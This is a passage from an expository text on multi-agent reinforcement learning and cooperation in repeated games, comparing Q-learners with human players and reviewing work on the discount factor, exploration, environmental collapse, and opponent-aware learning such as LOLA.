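Kasberger and colleagues varied both γ and the payoffs, and gave the same games to Q-learners and to people. They combined the three versions of the students' game (R = 32, 40 and 48) with four discount factors (γ = 0.50, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.95). Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in all twelve resulting games except the one with R = 32 and γ = 0.50.

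In the baseline experiment, the learners remember one round and have a learning rate of 0.15. Each has its own table, unlike the two copies in Bertrand and colleagues' proof. They begin by moving at random and gradually explore less. After about 8,800 rounds, the chance of a random move has fallen to 1 per cent. Training ends when neither learner has changed its preferred action in any situation for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds at most. The pair then plays another 1,000 rounds without learning or exploring, and Kasberger and colleagues calculate the cooperation rate from these rounds. They use 1,000 new pairs for each game.

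For people, γ was again the probability that a game continued for another round. Earlier laboratory experiments had covered eight of the twelve games. Kasberger and colleagues ran the other four, with R at 40 or 48 and γ at 0.90 or 0.95, using 240 new participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam. Each participant played up to 15 repeated games, keeping the same partner throughout a game and switching to another from a group of ten for the next.

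### Cooperation rates

The table gives the percentage of moves that were cooperative. In the last column, the learners explored for much longer during training.

| γ | R | People | Q-learners, baseline | Q-learners, long exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 32 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 40 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 48 | 45 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 60 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 48 | 68 | 31 | 27 |
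| 0.90 | 32 | 36 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 80 | 39 | 20 |
| 0.90 | 48 | 89 | 66 | 81 |
| 0.95 | 32 | 52 | 38 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 83 | 55 | 85 |
| 0.95 | 48 | 88 | 60 | 91 |

In the baseline, cooperation rises with both γ and R, except at R = 48, where it falls from 66 to 60 per cent as γ goes from 0.90 to 0.95. Kasberger and colleagues write that the rates do not exceed 60 per cent, but their table gives 66. People cooperated more than the baseline learners in all twelve games, and significantly more in eight.

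The widest gap between people and Q-learners is at γ = 0.75 and R = 40. Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift are both equilibria there, and cooperation is risk dominant. People cooperated 60 per cent of the time, but almost 99 per cent of the learners ended up playing always defect. Longer exploration did not help them cooperate.

Some of the averages combine very different outcomes. At γ = 0.90 and R = 40, the learners' average of 39 per cent has a standard deviation of 45 points, close to the largest possible for that average, so most pairs must have cooperated either nearly always or hardly ever. This probably explains why the 41-point gap between learners and people in that game is not significant, while an 8-point gap at γ = 0.50 and R = 32 is. Kasberger and colleagues used a test that compares ranks, and a pair that always cooperates ranks above every human group that sometimes does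 not.

In two pairs of games, γ differs but defection's basin of attraction is about the same size, which allows the comparison suggested at the end of the previous section. In the first pair, the baseline learners cooperated 66 per cent of the time at R = 48 and γ = 0.90, and 55 per cent at R = 40 and γ = 0.95. In the second, they cooperated 39 per cent of the time at R = 40 and γ = 0.90 (basin 0.09), and 38 per cent at R = 32 and γ = 0.95 (basin 0.10). The more patient baseline learners did not cooperate more in either pair. With long exploration, the more patient learners cooperated slightly more in the first pair and less in the second. So there is no clear sign that a higher γ helps these learners cooperate, beyond making cooperation less risky.

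### People need practice to respond to γ

The human rates average over every round, including those in which people were still finding out how the game works, whereas the learners' rates were measured after training. In the four new games, people cooperated 68 to 73 per cent of the time in their first repeated game and 86 to 99 per cent in their last, so the averages understate how much experienced people cooperate in these games. Where cooperation is not an equilibrium, the averages overstate it, since the students in Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment cooperated less and less in such a game. Beginners therefore probably account for part of people's lead over the learners at γ = 0.50.

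Experience also changes how strongly people react to γ. In 1978, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan had people play one repeated game per setting, and found first-round cooperation of 19 per cent at a continuation probability of 0.105 and 36 per cent at 0.895. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey that appeared in its final form in 2018, pooled 15 later studies with 2,415 participants, who each played several games. From these data they predicted first-round cooperation for the payoffs used in 1978:

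| Repeated game in the session | γ = 0.105 | γ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 62% |
| Seventh | 30% | 69% |
| Fifteenth | 20% | 81% |

The fitted effect of γ grows from 13 to 61 percentage points, and the direct evidence agrees with this. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó also compared games that might stop after any round with games of the same expected length and a known end. People cooperated more when the end was uncertain, so the prospect of another round matters to them, not just the number of rounds.

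Even with experience, people do not always cooperate in a favourable game. In the survey, first-round cooperation in the seventh game averaged 56 per cent where cooperation was risk dominant and 16 per cent where it was not. But at γ = 0.875 the rate was 86 per cent in one risk-dominant game and about a third in another, where players lost much more by cooperating with a defector. People also respond to chance events. They were 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so, and about 6 points more likely if the previous game had lasted 15 rounds instead of 5.

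Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, built these reactions into a simple model of human play. A simulated player's initial probability of cooperating in the first round of a game is higher when γ is further above the risk-dominance threshold. After each game, the payoff makes the player more likely to repeat its opening move, and nothing else changes with experience. In later rounds, players usually cooperate if both cooperated in the previous round, usually defect if both defected, and cooperate about a third of the time if their moves differed. On data from 161 laboratory sessions with 2,612 participants, this six-parameter model predicted cooperation in new sessions at least as well as the machine-learning methods it was compared with.

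People can also be described fairly well as reinforcement learners, though they have much less to learn than a Q-learner. In Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's model, players already have responses to each other's moves that give some protection against defectors, and they only have to learn their opening move. A Q-learner has to learn the responses as well, from a co-player whose own responses are still changing. Kasberger and colleagues similarly note that people have been learning to cooperate all their lives, while the algorithms start from nothing.

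The simulations are also a reason for caution about the human figures. When γ is only slightly above the risk-dominance threshold, simulated groups with identical learning rules can reach very different cooperation rates, because early luck with partners reinforces different opening moves. Even after 10,000 repeated games, the middle 90 per cent of simulated outcomes in such games run from 0 to 79 per cent cooperation. The game with R = 40 and γ = 0.75 is one of these, and its human average comes from six groups. Another six might well average some way from 60 per cent, though a result near the learners' 0.35 is unlikely.

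People respond to γ even when they know their partner's strategy, so uncertainty about the partner is not the only reason they do. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) had people play against a robot and told them it used grim trigger. First-round cooperation still rose with the continuation probability, and it was higher overall than theory predicts. Concern for a partner cannot explain this result, because no other person's payoff was at stake.

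### Longer exploration

In the runs with long exploration, the probability of a random move fell fifty times more slowly and took about 440,000 rounds to reach 1 per cent. At γ = 0.95, these learners cooperated more than people did, by 2 percentage points with R = 40 and 4 points with R = 48. In most of the less favourable games, they cooperated less than with shorter exploration.

In a separate check, Kasberger and colleagues kept exploration at or above 5 per cent throughout training. This resembles the test described earlier, in which cooperation that rests on an equilibrium should survive a higher exploration rate. At γ = 0.95, cooperation was 92 per cent at R = 48 and 74 per cent at R = 40, but only 0.4 per cent at R = 32.

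In the game with R = 32, unlike in the other two, win-stay, lose-shift is not an equilibrium at any γ, so learners with one round of memory would have to rely on grim trigger. After long exploration at γ = 0.95, 92 per cent of them always defected. Three rounds of punishment would also deter defection at this γ, but learners need a memory of three rounds to carry them out. Cooperation after long exploration was about 8 per cent with a memory of one or two rounds and 19 per cent with a memory of three. This fits the deviation calculation, though Kasberger and colleagues do not report which strategies these learners used.

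The available equilibria do not fully explain the level of cooperation. At R = 40 and γ = 0.90, win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium, yet cooperation fell from 39 to 20 per cent with long exploration, and to 3 per cent when exploration never dropped below 5 per cent.

The learning rate had a less regular effect. In the games with γ of at least 0.90 and R of at least 40, about 70 per cent of learners always defected at a learning rate of 0.05, compared with around 20 per cent at higher rates. This is closer to Geng and colleagues' account, in which larger updates help learners escape defection, than to the accounts that favour slow learning. But exploration was short in these runs, with about 20 purely random visits to each table entry, and at a learning rate of 0.05 an entry retains over a third of its starting value after 20 updates. The slow learners may have stopped exploring before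 their tables were accurate.

Kasberger and colleagues tried 25 pairs of learning and exploration rates at each of three memory lengths. With every combination, people cooperated more than the Q-learners, by 20 to 50 percentage points on average over the twelve games.

### Win-shift, lose-shift

With one round of memory, a learner's strategy can be read directly from its table. In the four games with high γ and R, people mostly used tit-for-tat, grim trigger or close variants of them, which together made up 83 to 95 per cent of the estimated strategies. The learners used tit-for-tat less often and many learned win-stay, lose-shift, which people did not use in these games. At R = 48, however, the most common strategy among patient learners was one that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift, lose-shift. It is the same policy as the lose-shift in Bertrand and colleagues' proof:

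| After the last round | Win-shift, lose-shift | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | defect | cooperate |
| Only the co-player defected | defect | defect |
| Only this player defected | defect | defect |
| Both defected | cooperate | cooperate |

Two players using win-shift, lose-shift alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. At R = 48 they each get 48, 25, 48, 25 and so on. A pair like this counts as 50 per cent cooperative, although neither player ever rewards cooperation.

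Win-shift, lose-shift is easy to exploit. A co-player who always defects gets 50 points in the rounds when the other player cooperates and 25 in the rounds between, while the other player gets 12 and 25. After cooperating, a player using the strategy defects in the next round whatever the co-player did, then cooperates again if both have defected. Defecting when that player cooperates therefore gains the co-player 50 − R points with no later loss, so the strategy is not an equilibrium against itself at any γ.

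The learners reach it from mutual defection, as in the first step of that proof, but because they have separate tables, both must happen to switch to cooperating after mutual defection at about the same time. They then receive R, which reinforces the switch, but they still defect after mutual cooperation, so the cycle begins.

Defecting in the cooperative round would pay slightly more, but neither learner discovers this. Kasberger and colleagues attribute this to a table entry that does not yet reflect the co-player's new behaviour. With R = 48 and γ = 0.95, the established cycle is worth 724 from the start of a mutual-defection round. Cooperating after mutual defection is then worth 48 + 0.95 × 724, or 736, and defecting alone is worth 50 + 0.95 × 724, or 738. But the learner estimates the value of defecting alone using its entry for the situation in which only it has defected. That situation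 becomes rare as exploration fades, so the entry may still reflect a time when both players always defected, which is worth 500. Defecting alone then appears to be worth only 50 + 0.95 × 500, or 525, and the learner keeps cooperating.

A smaller error in the entry, just over 2 points in 724, is enough to hide the advantage of defecting. At R = 40, the error would have to be more than 10 points, which helps to explain why the strategy is much rarer there.

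This also suggests why patience favours the cycle. At R = 48, defecting alone gains 2 points at every γ. But the outdated entry can be wrong by as much as the difference in value between the cycle and permanent defection, which grows from 39 points at γ = 0.75 to 109 at 0.90 and 224 at 0.95. Over the same range, the share of learners using win-shift, lose-shift rose from 38 to 56 and then 64 per cent.

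The fall in cooperation at R = 48 follows from these shares. Between γ = 0.90 and 0.95, the combined share of always cooperate, win-stay-lose-shift and tit-for-tat dropped by 11 percentage points, while always defect stayed at about 3 per cent. If the learners behind this drop had all gone from full to half cooperation, average cooperation would have fallen by 5.5 points, close to the actual fall of 6. People's cooperation also fell between these two games, but only by about one point, which is too little to mean much with six groups per game.

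### How much depends on the starting values

The fall in cooperation at high γ is less robust than the strategy behind it. The baseline tables start at about 6/(1 − γ), less than a player would get by receiving the worst payoff, 12, in every round. Kasberger and colleagues also tried five other sets of starting values, and in four of them cooperation at R = 48 rose between γ = 0.90 and 0.95, though in some cases only slightly. It also rose when the learners explored for longer.

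They conclude that starting values matter less than exploration, because the learners find much the same strategies whatever the starting values. That holds for the strategies, but less so for how much the most patient learners cooperate. At R = 48 and γ = 0.90, all six sets of starting values gave cooperation rates between 66 and 68 per cent. At γ = 0.95, the rates ranged from 60 to 75 per cent, and were highest for tables that started at the best possible value, 50/(1 − γ).

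A likely reason is that starting values fade more slowly when γ is high. Each update adds the reward to γ times another entry in the same table, which began at a similar value, so a high γ keeps more of the starting value. High starting values help because, as in Bertrand and colleagues' proof, they lead learners to try cooperating after mutual cooperation, which ends the alternating cycle.

### New partners after every game

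The people in these experiments changed partners after each repeated game, but the learners kept the same partner throughout training. Kasberger and colleagues therefore tried two other arrangements. In one, the same two learners played many separate games of random length, each with its own first round. Cooperation rates were similar to the baseline, and the two "shift" strategies still accounted for most of the cooperation. Cooperation also still fell at R = 48.

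In the other arrangement, ten learners change partners at random after every game, as people did in the laboratory. Cooperation stayed below 10 per cent in every game except the two with γ = 0.95 and R of 40 or 48. At γ = 0.90 and R = 48, people matched in the same way cooperated 89 per cent of the time. The gap between learners and people was therefore much larger in this arrangement, which is closer to the laboratory conditions, than in the previous one.

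Win-shift, lose-shift disappeared, and most of the remaining cooperation came from grim trigger. The mixture of co-players is a more likely cause than fresh starts, which cannot be responsible alone because learners with a fixed partner had them too. Against a partner who always defects, a learner playing grim trigger gives up 13 points once per game, while one playing win-shift, lose-shift gives up that many every second round. The cycle also requires two tables that have adjusted to each other, and a learner with nine possible partners has little chance to adjust to any one of them.

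Training with ten learners also takes longer, because all ten have to settle on a strategy. Kasberger and colleagues say this may explain some of the differences, and leave the question to future research.

The contrast between the two kinds of matching may overstate how rarely fixed partners learn grim trigger. Two grim-trigger learners can have the same tables as a cooperating pair and still defect permanently, if an exploratory move has set off the punishment. Kasberger and colleagues count such learners as always defecting when training ends outside mutual cooperation. This describes their behaviour correctly, but some of the learners in the "always defect" share had learned to punish defection and then got stuck defecting.

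### Tables and short memories

All these learners use tables and remember at most three rounds. In the baseline, a longer memory did not bring them closer to people. At R = 48 and γ = 0.95, cooperation fell from 60 per cent with one round of memory to 49 with two and 46 with three. Some learners with more memory learned slower versions of win-shift, lose-shift. One version cooperates only after two rounds of mutual defection, so a pair using it cooperates in only one round out of three. After long exploration, however, learners with two rounds of memory cooperated 12 to 14 percentage points more than people did at γ = 0.95 with R of 40 or 48.

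The learners also update only the entry for the action they just took. In work by Marta Boczoń and others, learners that also updated the entry for the action they had not taken cooperated less. Kasberger and colleagues cite this result and limit their conclusions accordingly.

They also did not pair people with algorithms. *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues, 2024) paired them online, using some algorithms that imitated people and others that maximised profit. How much people cooperated depended on which kind they faced, and the theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted their behaviour better against the profit-maximising kind.

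It is an open question whether a different way of representing the past would close the gap, and tables are of little use for answering it. Each extra round of memory multiplies the number of situations by four, so a learner that remembered ten rounds would need a table covering more than a million situations.

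## Patience in the Gathering and Wolfpack games

Neural networks can learn in games where an agent moves around a map and no single action amounts to cooperating or defecting. Overfishing a shared sea, for example, takes hundreds of decisions about where to sail and when to cast the nets, few of which look selfish on their own. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, therefore treated cooperation as a property of a whole policy, the rule that connects what an agent sees to what it does. They trained independent learners in two small video games, and when they varied the discount factor γ in one experiment, the more patient agents defected more.

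### A social dilemma between policies

Leibo and colleagues decide whether a game of this kind is a social dilemma by reducing it to a table of four payoffs. They class one set of policies as cooperative and another as defecting, have policies from these sets play each other, and record what each player earns. R is what a player gets when both use cooperative policies, and P is what a player gets when both use defecting ones. When one player cooperates and the other defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The table is called an empirical payoff matrix because its numbers come from simulated play rather than from the rules of the game.

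A game is a sequential social dilemma if, from some starting state, these payoffs satisfy four conditions:

- R > P, so mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection.
- R > S, so mutual cooperation is better than being exploited.
- 2R > T + S, so the players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other.
- T > R or P > S. The first inequality is "greed", a reason to defect against a cooperator. The second is "fear", a reason to defect against a defector.

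In the prisoner's dilemma, players have two motives to defect, greed and fear. In the stag hunt they have only fear, and in chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for everyone, they have only greed.

Researchers must choose which policies count as cooperative. Leibo and colleagues measure a behaviour that comes in degrees, such as how often an agent attacks, and set one cut-off for cooperation and another for defection. Policies between the two cut-offs count as neither. In the formal definition, the four payoffs are discounted totals, so a game can be a dilemma at one discount factor γ and not at another.

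### Apples and wolves

In Gathering, two players collect apples on a grid. Each apple is worth 1 point and grows back after a fixed number of steps. A player can also fire a beam in a straight line, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself until the rival returns. Leibo and colleagues measure defection by how often an agent fires while both players are on the map.

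In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, each wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The idea is that a lone wolf risks losing the carcass to scavengers. The measure of defection is how often a wolf captures the prey alone.

Each agent was a deep Q-network with two hidden layers of 32 units, which is tiny by later standards. Its input was a colour image of the squares around it, reaching 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side, and it chose among eight actions. The share of random moves fell from 100 to 10 per cent during training. By default γ was 0.99, which gives a planning horizon of about 100 steps, a tenth of a 1,000-step episode.

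After 40 million training steps in Gathering, agents fired at each other most where apples grew back slowly and a hit removed the rival for a long time. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted, and when the rate of firing changed with further training, it nearly always rose. Leibo and colleagues call the length of removal the "conflict cost", but a longer removal also gives the attacker more time alone with the apples. In Wolfpack, agents hunted together more when the bonus for joint captures or the capture radius was larger.

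The researchers then built the payoff matrices. For Gathering, they took cooperative policies from agents trained with plentiful apples and brief removal, and defecting policies from agents trained with scarce apples and long removal. Most of the resulting social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, whereas a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never does. In Wolfpack, they found prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and games of chicken, depending on the bonus and the radius.

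### More patient agents defected more

Leibo and colleagues compared agents with different discount factors (γ) across a range of environments. In both games, the more patient agents, those with higher γ, defected more readily, except in Gathering with very abundant apples, where even they did not learn to attack. Leibo and colleagues plot the differences as curves, but they do not state in the text which values of γ they compared or how large the effect was, so the experiment gives no usable estimate of how much patience matters.

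They suggest that in Gathering the reward for attacking comes late. Suppose, for example, that two peaceful agents each collect an apple every ten steps, and that either would collect one every five if alone. An attacker spends ten steps hunting down its rival and collects nothing during that time. The rival is then removed for 25 steps. The attacker gives up 1 apple and later gains 2.5 extra.

At γ = 0.99, attacking gains about 1.05 apples after discounting. At γ = 0.9, it loses about 0.33, because the ten steps of hunting come first and are discounted less. Attacking is therefore worthwhile only when γ is above about 0.945. Grim trigger in the iterated prisoner's dilemma also has a minimum γ, but it is the minimum for cooperation to be worthwhile.

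The other results fit the same arithmetic. If removal lasts ten steps or less, attacking does not increase an agent's return at any γ below 1. If apples grow back faster than one agent can collect them, being alone brings no extra apples and patience makes no difference, which is how Leibo and colleagues explain their exception. In this example, γ also changes the type of game. Attacking a peaceful rival earns less than leaving it alone at γ = 0.9 but more at γ = 0.99, so greed is present only in the second case.

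These results are consistent with the folk theorem, which needs players who can respond to what happened earlier. These agents choose their actions from the current picture alone. An agent that comes back after a removal can't tell who fired at it, or whether anyone did, so it can't play tit-for-tat or grim trigger. The attacker therefore gets its delayed gain without the delayed punishment that would offset it. Agents with a memory might have learned to retaliate, and then a higher γ would have given more weight to both the gain and the punishment.

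Patience therefore favours cooperation only if the later consequences of defecting are bad for the defector. A higher γ gives more weight to everything that happens later, so it harms cooperation if those consequences are good. In the prisoner's dilemma, the gain from defecting is immediate by construction, so any later consequence can only come from the co-player's response. In a game with space and time, an agent that defects can also be giving up reward now to get more later.

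The effect of γ in Wolfpack is harder to explain, and Leibo and colleagues offer no reason for it. The incentives seem to favor the opposite effect, because a more patient wolf should be more willing to wait for its partner. Suppose a wolf could capture the prey now or wait 20 steps for its partner. Counting only that capture, the wolf does better by waiting at γ = 0.9 only if the joint reward is more than 8.2 times the lone one, but at γ = 0.99 a ratio of 1.22 is enough. Waiting also delays later captures, which raises both thresholds without changing their order.

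Perhaps a higher γ makes the values harder to learn, so agents tend to learn whichever policy is simpler. In Wolfpack, the simpler policy is to hunt alone, since a lone hunter can ignore its partner. But in Gathering it is to collect apples peacefully, so patient agents should have been less aggressive there, and they were more aggressive. The two results may well have different causes.

Leibo and colleagues found that ease of learning matters. Agents with larger networks defected more in Gathering, where an attacker has to learn to aim at a moving target, and less in Wolfpack, where cooperation takes more coordination. Storing more past experience for training reduced defection in both games. They think the extra experience helps agents dodge the beam in Gathering and coordinate in Wolfpack. A payoff matrix doesn't show how hard each policy is to learn, so the same learners can behave differently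 in two games with the same matrix.

### When the environment punishes defection later

Defection can also hurt the defector later, even if nobody retaliates. If a crew's overfishing makes the stock collapse, that crew catches less next year. In *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*, Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2020) studied a model of this kind with climate change in mind. They examined how cooperation depends on the speed of collapse and recovery relative to the players' patience, the severity of the collapse, and the number of players. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020), they also studied learning agents in the same game, using an actor-critic method, in which an actor component chooses actions and a critic component estimates the discounted reward to come.

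Barfuss (2024) works out a two-player version in the lecture chapter *Dynamic Interactions*. The environment is either prosperous or degraded. In the prosperous state, the players face an ordinary public goods game. Each player can contribute 1 point, which the game multiplies by 1.2 and splits equally between the two. Each gets 0.2 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, that player loses 0.4 and the other gains 0.6.

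Each defector also adds to the risk of collapse. With a collapse parameter of 0.2, the chance of collapse per step is 0.1 if one player defects and 0.2 if both do. After a collapse, both players receive a fixed bad payoff in every step until the environment recovers, and their actions don't affect the recovery. The players can't respond to each other's past moves, so they can't retaliate.

Barfuss's formulas then give the lowest γ at which cooperating is the better policy:

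| Payoff per step after collapse | Chance of recovery per step | If the co-player cooperates | If the co-player defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| −0.5 | 0.01 | 0.81 | none |
| −1 | 0.5 | none below 1 | none |

In the top row, the game is a prisoner's dilemma for players with γ below 0.67. Between 0.67 and 0.91 it is a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other's choice. Above 0.91, cooperating is better whatever the other player does. This is the change from tragedy to "comedy" in the title of the 2020 paper.

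The top row also differs from the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where always defect is an equilibrium at every γ. Here a player who is patient enough does better by cooperating, even with a co-player who always defects, because one cooperator halves the risk of collapse. Mutual defection is therefore no longer an equilibrium when players are this patient, and the learners don't have to discover cooperation together.

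The other two rows show that this depends on the environment. If the collapse is half as bad, mutual defection remains an equilibrium however patient the players are. If the environment recovers in two steps on average, a player gains by defecting against a cooperator at every γ below 1. Like the one-round punishment in win-stay, lose-shift, a brief collapse causes a limited loss of reward, and patience can't make that loss any larger.

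Geng and colleagues tested Q-learners in a donation game with a changing environment. Cooperating always costs c, but it gives the co-player bA in a productive state A and only bB in a degraded state B. The next round is in state A if both players cooperate and in state B if either defects. The agents see the current state but not each other's last moves.

Two cooperative policies can be stable. An agent can cooperate in A and defect in B, which requires γ > c/bA, or cooperate in both states, which requires γ > c/(bA − bB). With c = 1, bA = 3 and bB = 1, the thresholds are 1/3 and 1/2:

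- Suppose that both agents cooperate in A and defect in B. As long as they stay in A, each gets 3 − 1 = 2 points a round, worth 2/(1 − γ) in total. An agent that defects gets 3 once and then 0 for ever, because the game moves to B and both defect there. Cooperating is better if 2/(1 − γ) > 3, or γ > 1/3.
- Suppose instead that both cooperate in both states. An agent that defects in A gets 3 instead of 2. In the next round, in B, both cooperate and each gets 1 − 1 = 0 instead of 2. That round restores state A, and play continues as before. The agent gains 1 point now and loses 2 points one round later, so cooperating is better if 2γ > 1, or γ > 1/2. In B, cooperating also costs 1 point now and brings 2 more in the next round, so the threshold is the same.

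The two policies resemble grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift, and exploration affects them much as it affects those strategies. If an agent's policy is to defect in B, an accidental defection leaves both players stuck there, so the policy is fragile when agents explore. In simulations with bA = 5, bB = 2, c = 1 and γ = 0.999, averaged over 100 runs, agents that began with tables favouring defection learned to cooperate in both states.

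The agents learned unconditional cooperation, which cannot be stable in the ordinary repeated donation game because a co-player could exploit it forever without losing anything. Here, exploiting it means losing the productive state. If the two states were equally productive, the exploiter would lose nothing, and no γ would be high enough to make unconditional cooperation stable.

A lone cooperator achieves less in this game than in Barfuss's. A single defection degrades the environment and only joint cooperation restores it, so an agent paired with a constant defector gains nothing by cooperating. Always defect remains stable at every γ. Geng and colleagues' agents had to escape it with the help of sampling noise and early exploration, as in the repeated game, and their result doesn't show that patience alone would have been enough.

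Larger groups limit the effect of patience further. Geng and colleagues also simulated a public goods game played in groups of k agents, in which the game multiplies contributions by 2.8 in the prosperous state and 1.2 in the degraded one. The chance of degradation equals the fraction of the group that defects, and recovery requires everyone to cooperate. Cooperation in both states is stable if

k < 2.8 + 1.6γ,

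provided that γ is at least 0.625. Groups of three meet this condition at any such γ, and groups of four need γ above 0.75. In a group of five, cooperation is not stable at any discount factor, because each member has too little influence on what happens to the environment.

In Gathering, an apple grows back after the same number of steps whatever the players do, so aggression does no lasting damage to the supply. These models therefore do not show that Leibo and colleagues were wrong about the game. If overharvesting destroyed the trees, patient agents would have a reason to hold back, although they would still have a reason to remove their rivals.

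### Keeping cooperation once agents have learned it

All these experiments test whether agents learn to cooperate. Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *After Cooperation Is Learned*, tested whether agents that already cooperate keep cooperating as training continues. They started each run from a policy they had confirmed was cooperative, resumed training, and tested the agents at regular intervals with learning switched off. They counted cooperation as lost when the agents failed five tests in a row.

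MinEx, one of Hao and colleagues' two environments, is a repeated game in which two agents produce and trade goods. Each is better at making one of the goods, so both gain if they specialise and trade. Under grim trigger, the lowest discount factor that supports cooperation is (T − R)/(T − P), the formula that also gives the threshold of (50 − R)/25 in the students' game. Hao and colleagues multiplied all rewards during training by a constant between 0.25 and 4. The constant cancels out of the formula, so the incentive to cooperate doesn't change.

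Hao and colleagues' agents used actor-critic learning, in which the actor and the critic often share most of a neural network. Correcting the critic's estimates can therefore also change layers that the actor relies on. The researchers compared this standard arrangement with one in which the critic could not change the shared layers, and with agents that had no critic. The table gives the percentage of MinEx runs that lost cooperation, with 60 runs per cell.

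| Rewards multiplied by | Critic changes shared layers | Critic cannot change them | No critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 50 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 93 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 100 | 7 | 0 |

Half of the standard agents stopped cooperating when rewards were left unchanged, even though cooperation was profitable and stable in theory. Larger rewards lead to larger corrections by the critic, which can push the actor away from a cooperative policy even when the game is otherwise unchanged.

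The standard agents often lost cooperation even when the effective discount factor was well above the threshold. In the three versions of MinEx, it exceeded the threshold by 0.416, 0.191 and 0.015, and over all reward scales the agents lost cooperation in 60, 44 and 45 per cent of runs respectively. They lost it soonest, on average, in the version with the widest margin. That version also had the largest difference in productivity between the agents' two goods, so its rewards may have been larger to begin with, which would have made the critic's corrections larger too.

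In the other environment, a small version of the game CleanUp, two agents harvest apples and must stop at times to clean a river, or pollution will reduce the harvest. Cooperation broke down only among the standard agents, in 11 of the 20 runs where Hao and colleagues multiplied rewards by four. These agents had learned to cooperate by imitating a scripted teacher, so the experiment shows how well they kept a policy that their own rewards had not led them to.

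The result also depends on the optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into changes in the network. The main MinEx runs used Adam, a common optimiser, and the CleanUp runs used plain gradient descent. When Hao and colleagues swapped the two, no MinEx agents lost cooperation, but CleanUp agents lost it in all three arrangements, including the one without a critic. So agents can lose cooperation through interference from the critic, but also in other ways.

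Hao and colleagues varied the size of the rewards, not γ, but their result suggests a risk for patient agents. The critic has to estimate discounted totals, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the total of a constant reward ten times larger, which is comparable to the sixteenfold range of reward scales in the experiment. A higher γ might therefore strengthen the incentive to cooperate but also make learned cooperation easier to lose, unless the designer rescales the critic's targets. An experiment could separate the two effects by raising γ and shrinking the rewards to match.

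Cooperation in a game can also rise and fall while a model is trained on other tasks. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a language model trained on a collective objective, and tests a smaller version at several stages of training on a public goods game it was not trained on. Average contributions reached 81 per cent of the available money at training step 100, fell to 31 per cent at step 150, and recovered only to 50–53 per cent by the end. The later versions still began each game generously, but in 71 per cent of their games nobody contributed in the final round, compared with 23 per cent at step 100. When players could punish each other, contributions stayed close to the maximum throughout training.

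## Agents that take the other agent's learning into account

An independent learner adjusts to what its co-player does but does not account for how its own behaviour changes what the co-player learns. Independent Q-learners sometimes reach cooperation in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, but independent agents that adjust their policies by gradient steps mostly end up defecting. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports this result over 50 training runs, even with γ set at 0.96 to give the agents the long horizon that cooperation requires.

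Their game is a donation game in which cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the co-player 2:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Player 1 defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

(Foerster and colleagues subtract 2 from every payoff, which makes no strategic difference. Adding it back puts their scores on the same scale as those of later experiments.)

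Grim trigger is an equilibrium in this game when γ is at least 0.5, and at γ = 0.96 defection's basin of attraction is only about 0.04. Yet pairs of independent learners averaged 0.02 points a round, where mutual defection gives 0 and mutual cooperation gives 1. Each policy consisted of five cooperation probabilities, so Foerster and colleagues could calculate the exact discounted return and its gradient. The agents defected with exact gradients just as they did with gradients estimated from play, so sampling noise did not cause the defection.

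A simplified case shows why patience does so little. In it, a co-player cooperates with probability a after the agent has cooperated, and with probability b after it has defected. By cooperating, the agent loses 1 point now and gains 2(a − b) points in the next round, so cooperation is worthwhile only if 2γ(a − b) > 1. At γ = 0.96, a must exceed b by more than 0.52. If a and b start at random values between 0 and 1, that happens about 11 per cent of the time, and even at γ = 1 the condition would be met only 12.5 per cent of the time. In all other cases the agent learns to defect more, whatever the co-player did last, which gives the co-player less reason to cooperate too.

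### One learning step ahead

Foerster and colleagues' method, LOLA (for "learning with opponent-learning awareness"), changes what the agent maximises. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two players' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their discounted returns. An independent learner moves θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent tries to raise

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × (the gradient of V₂ with respect to θ₂).

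Here Δθ₂ is the next learning step that the agent expects from its co-player, and η is the co-player's learning rate. The step depends on θ₁ because the agent's policy determines which changes would increase the co-player's return. LOLA differentiates through this step, which adds a second term to the ordinary gradient. This term is the product of how much the agent gains from a change in the co-player's policy and how much the agent's own policy can influence that change.

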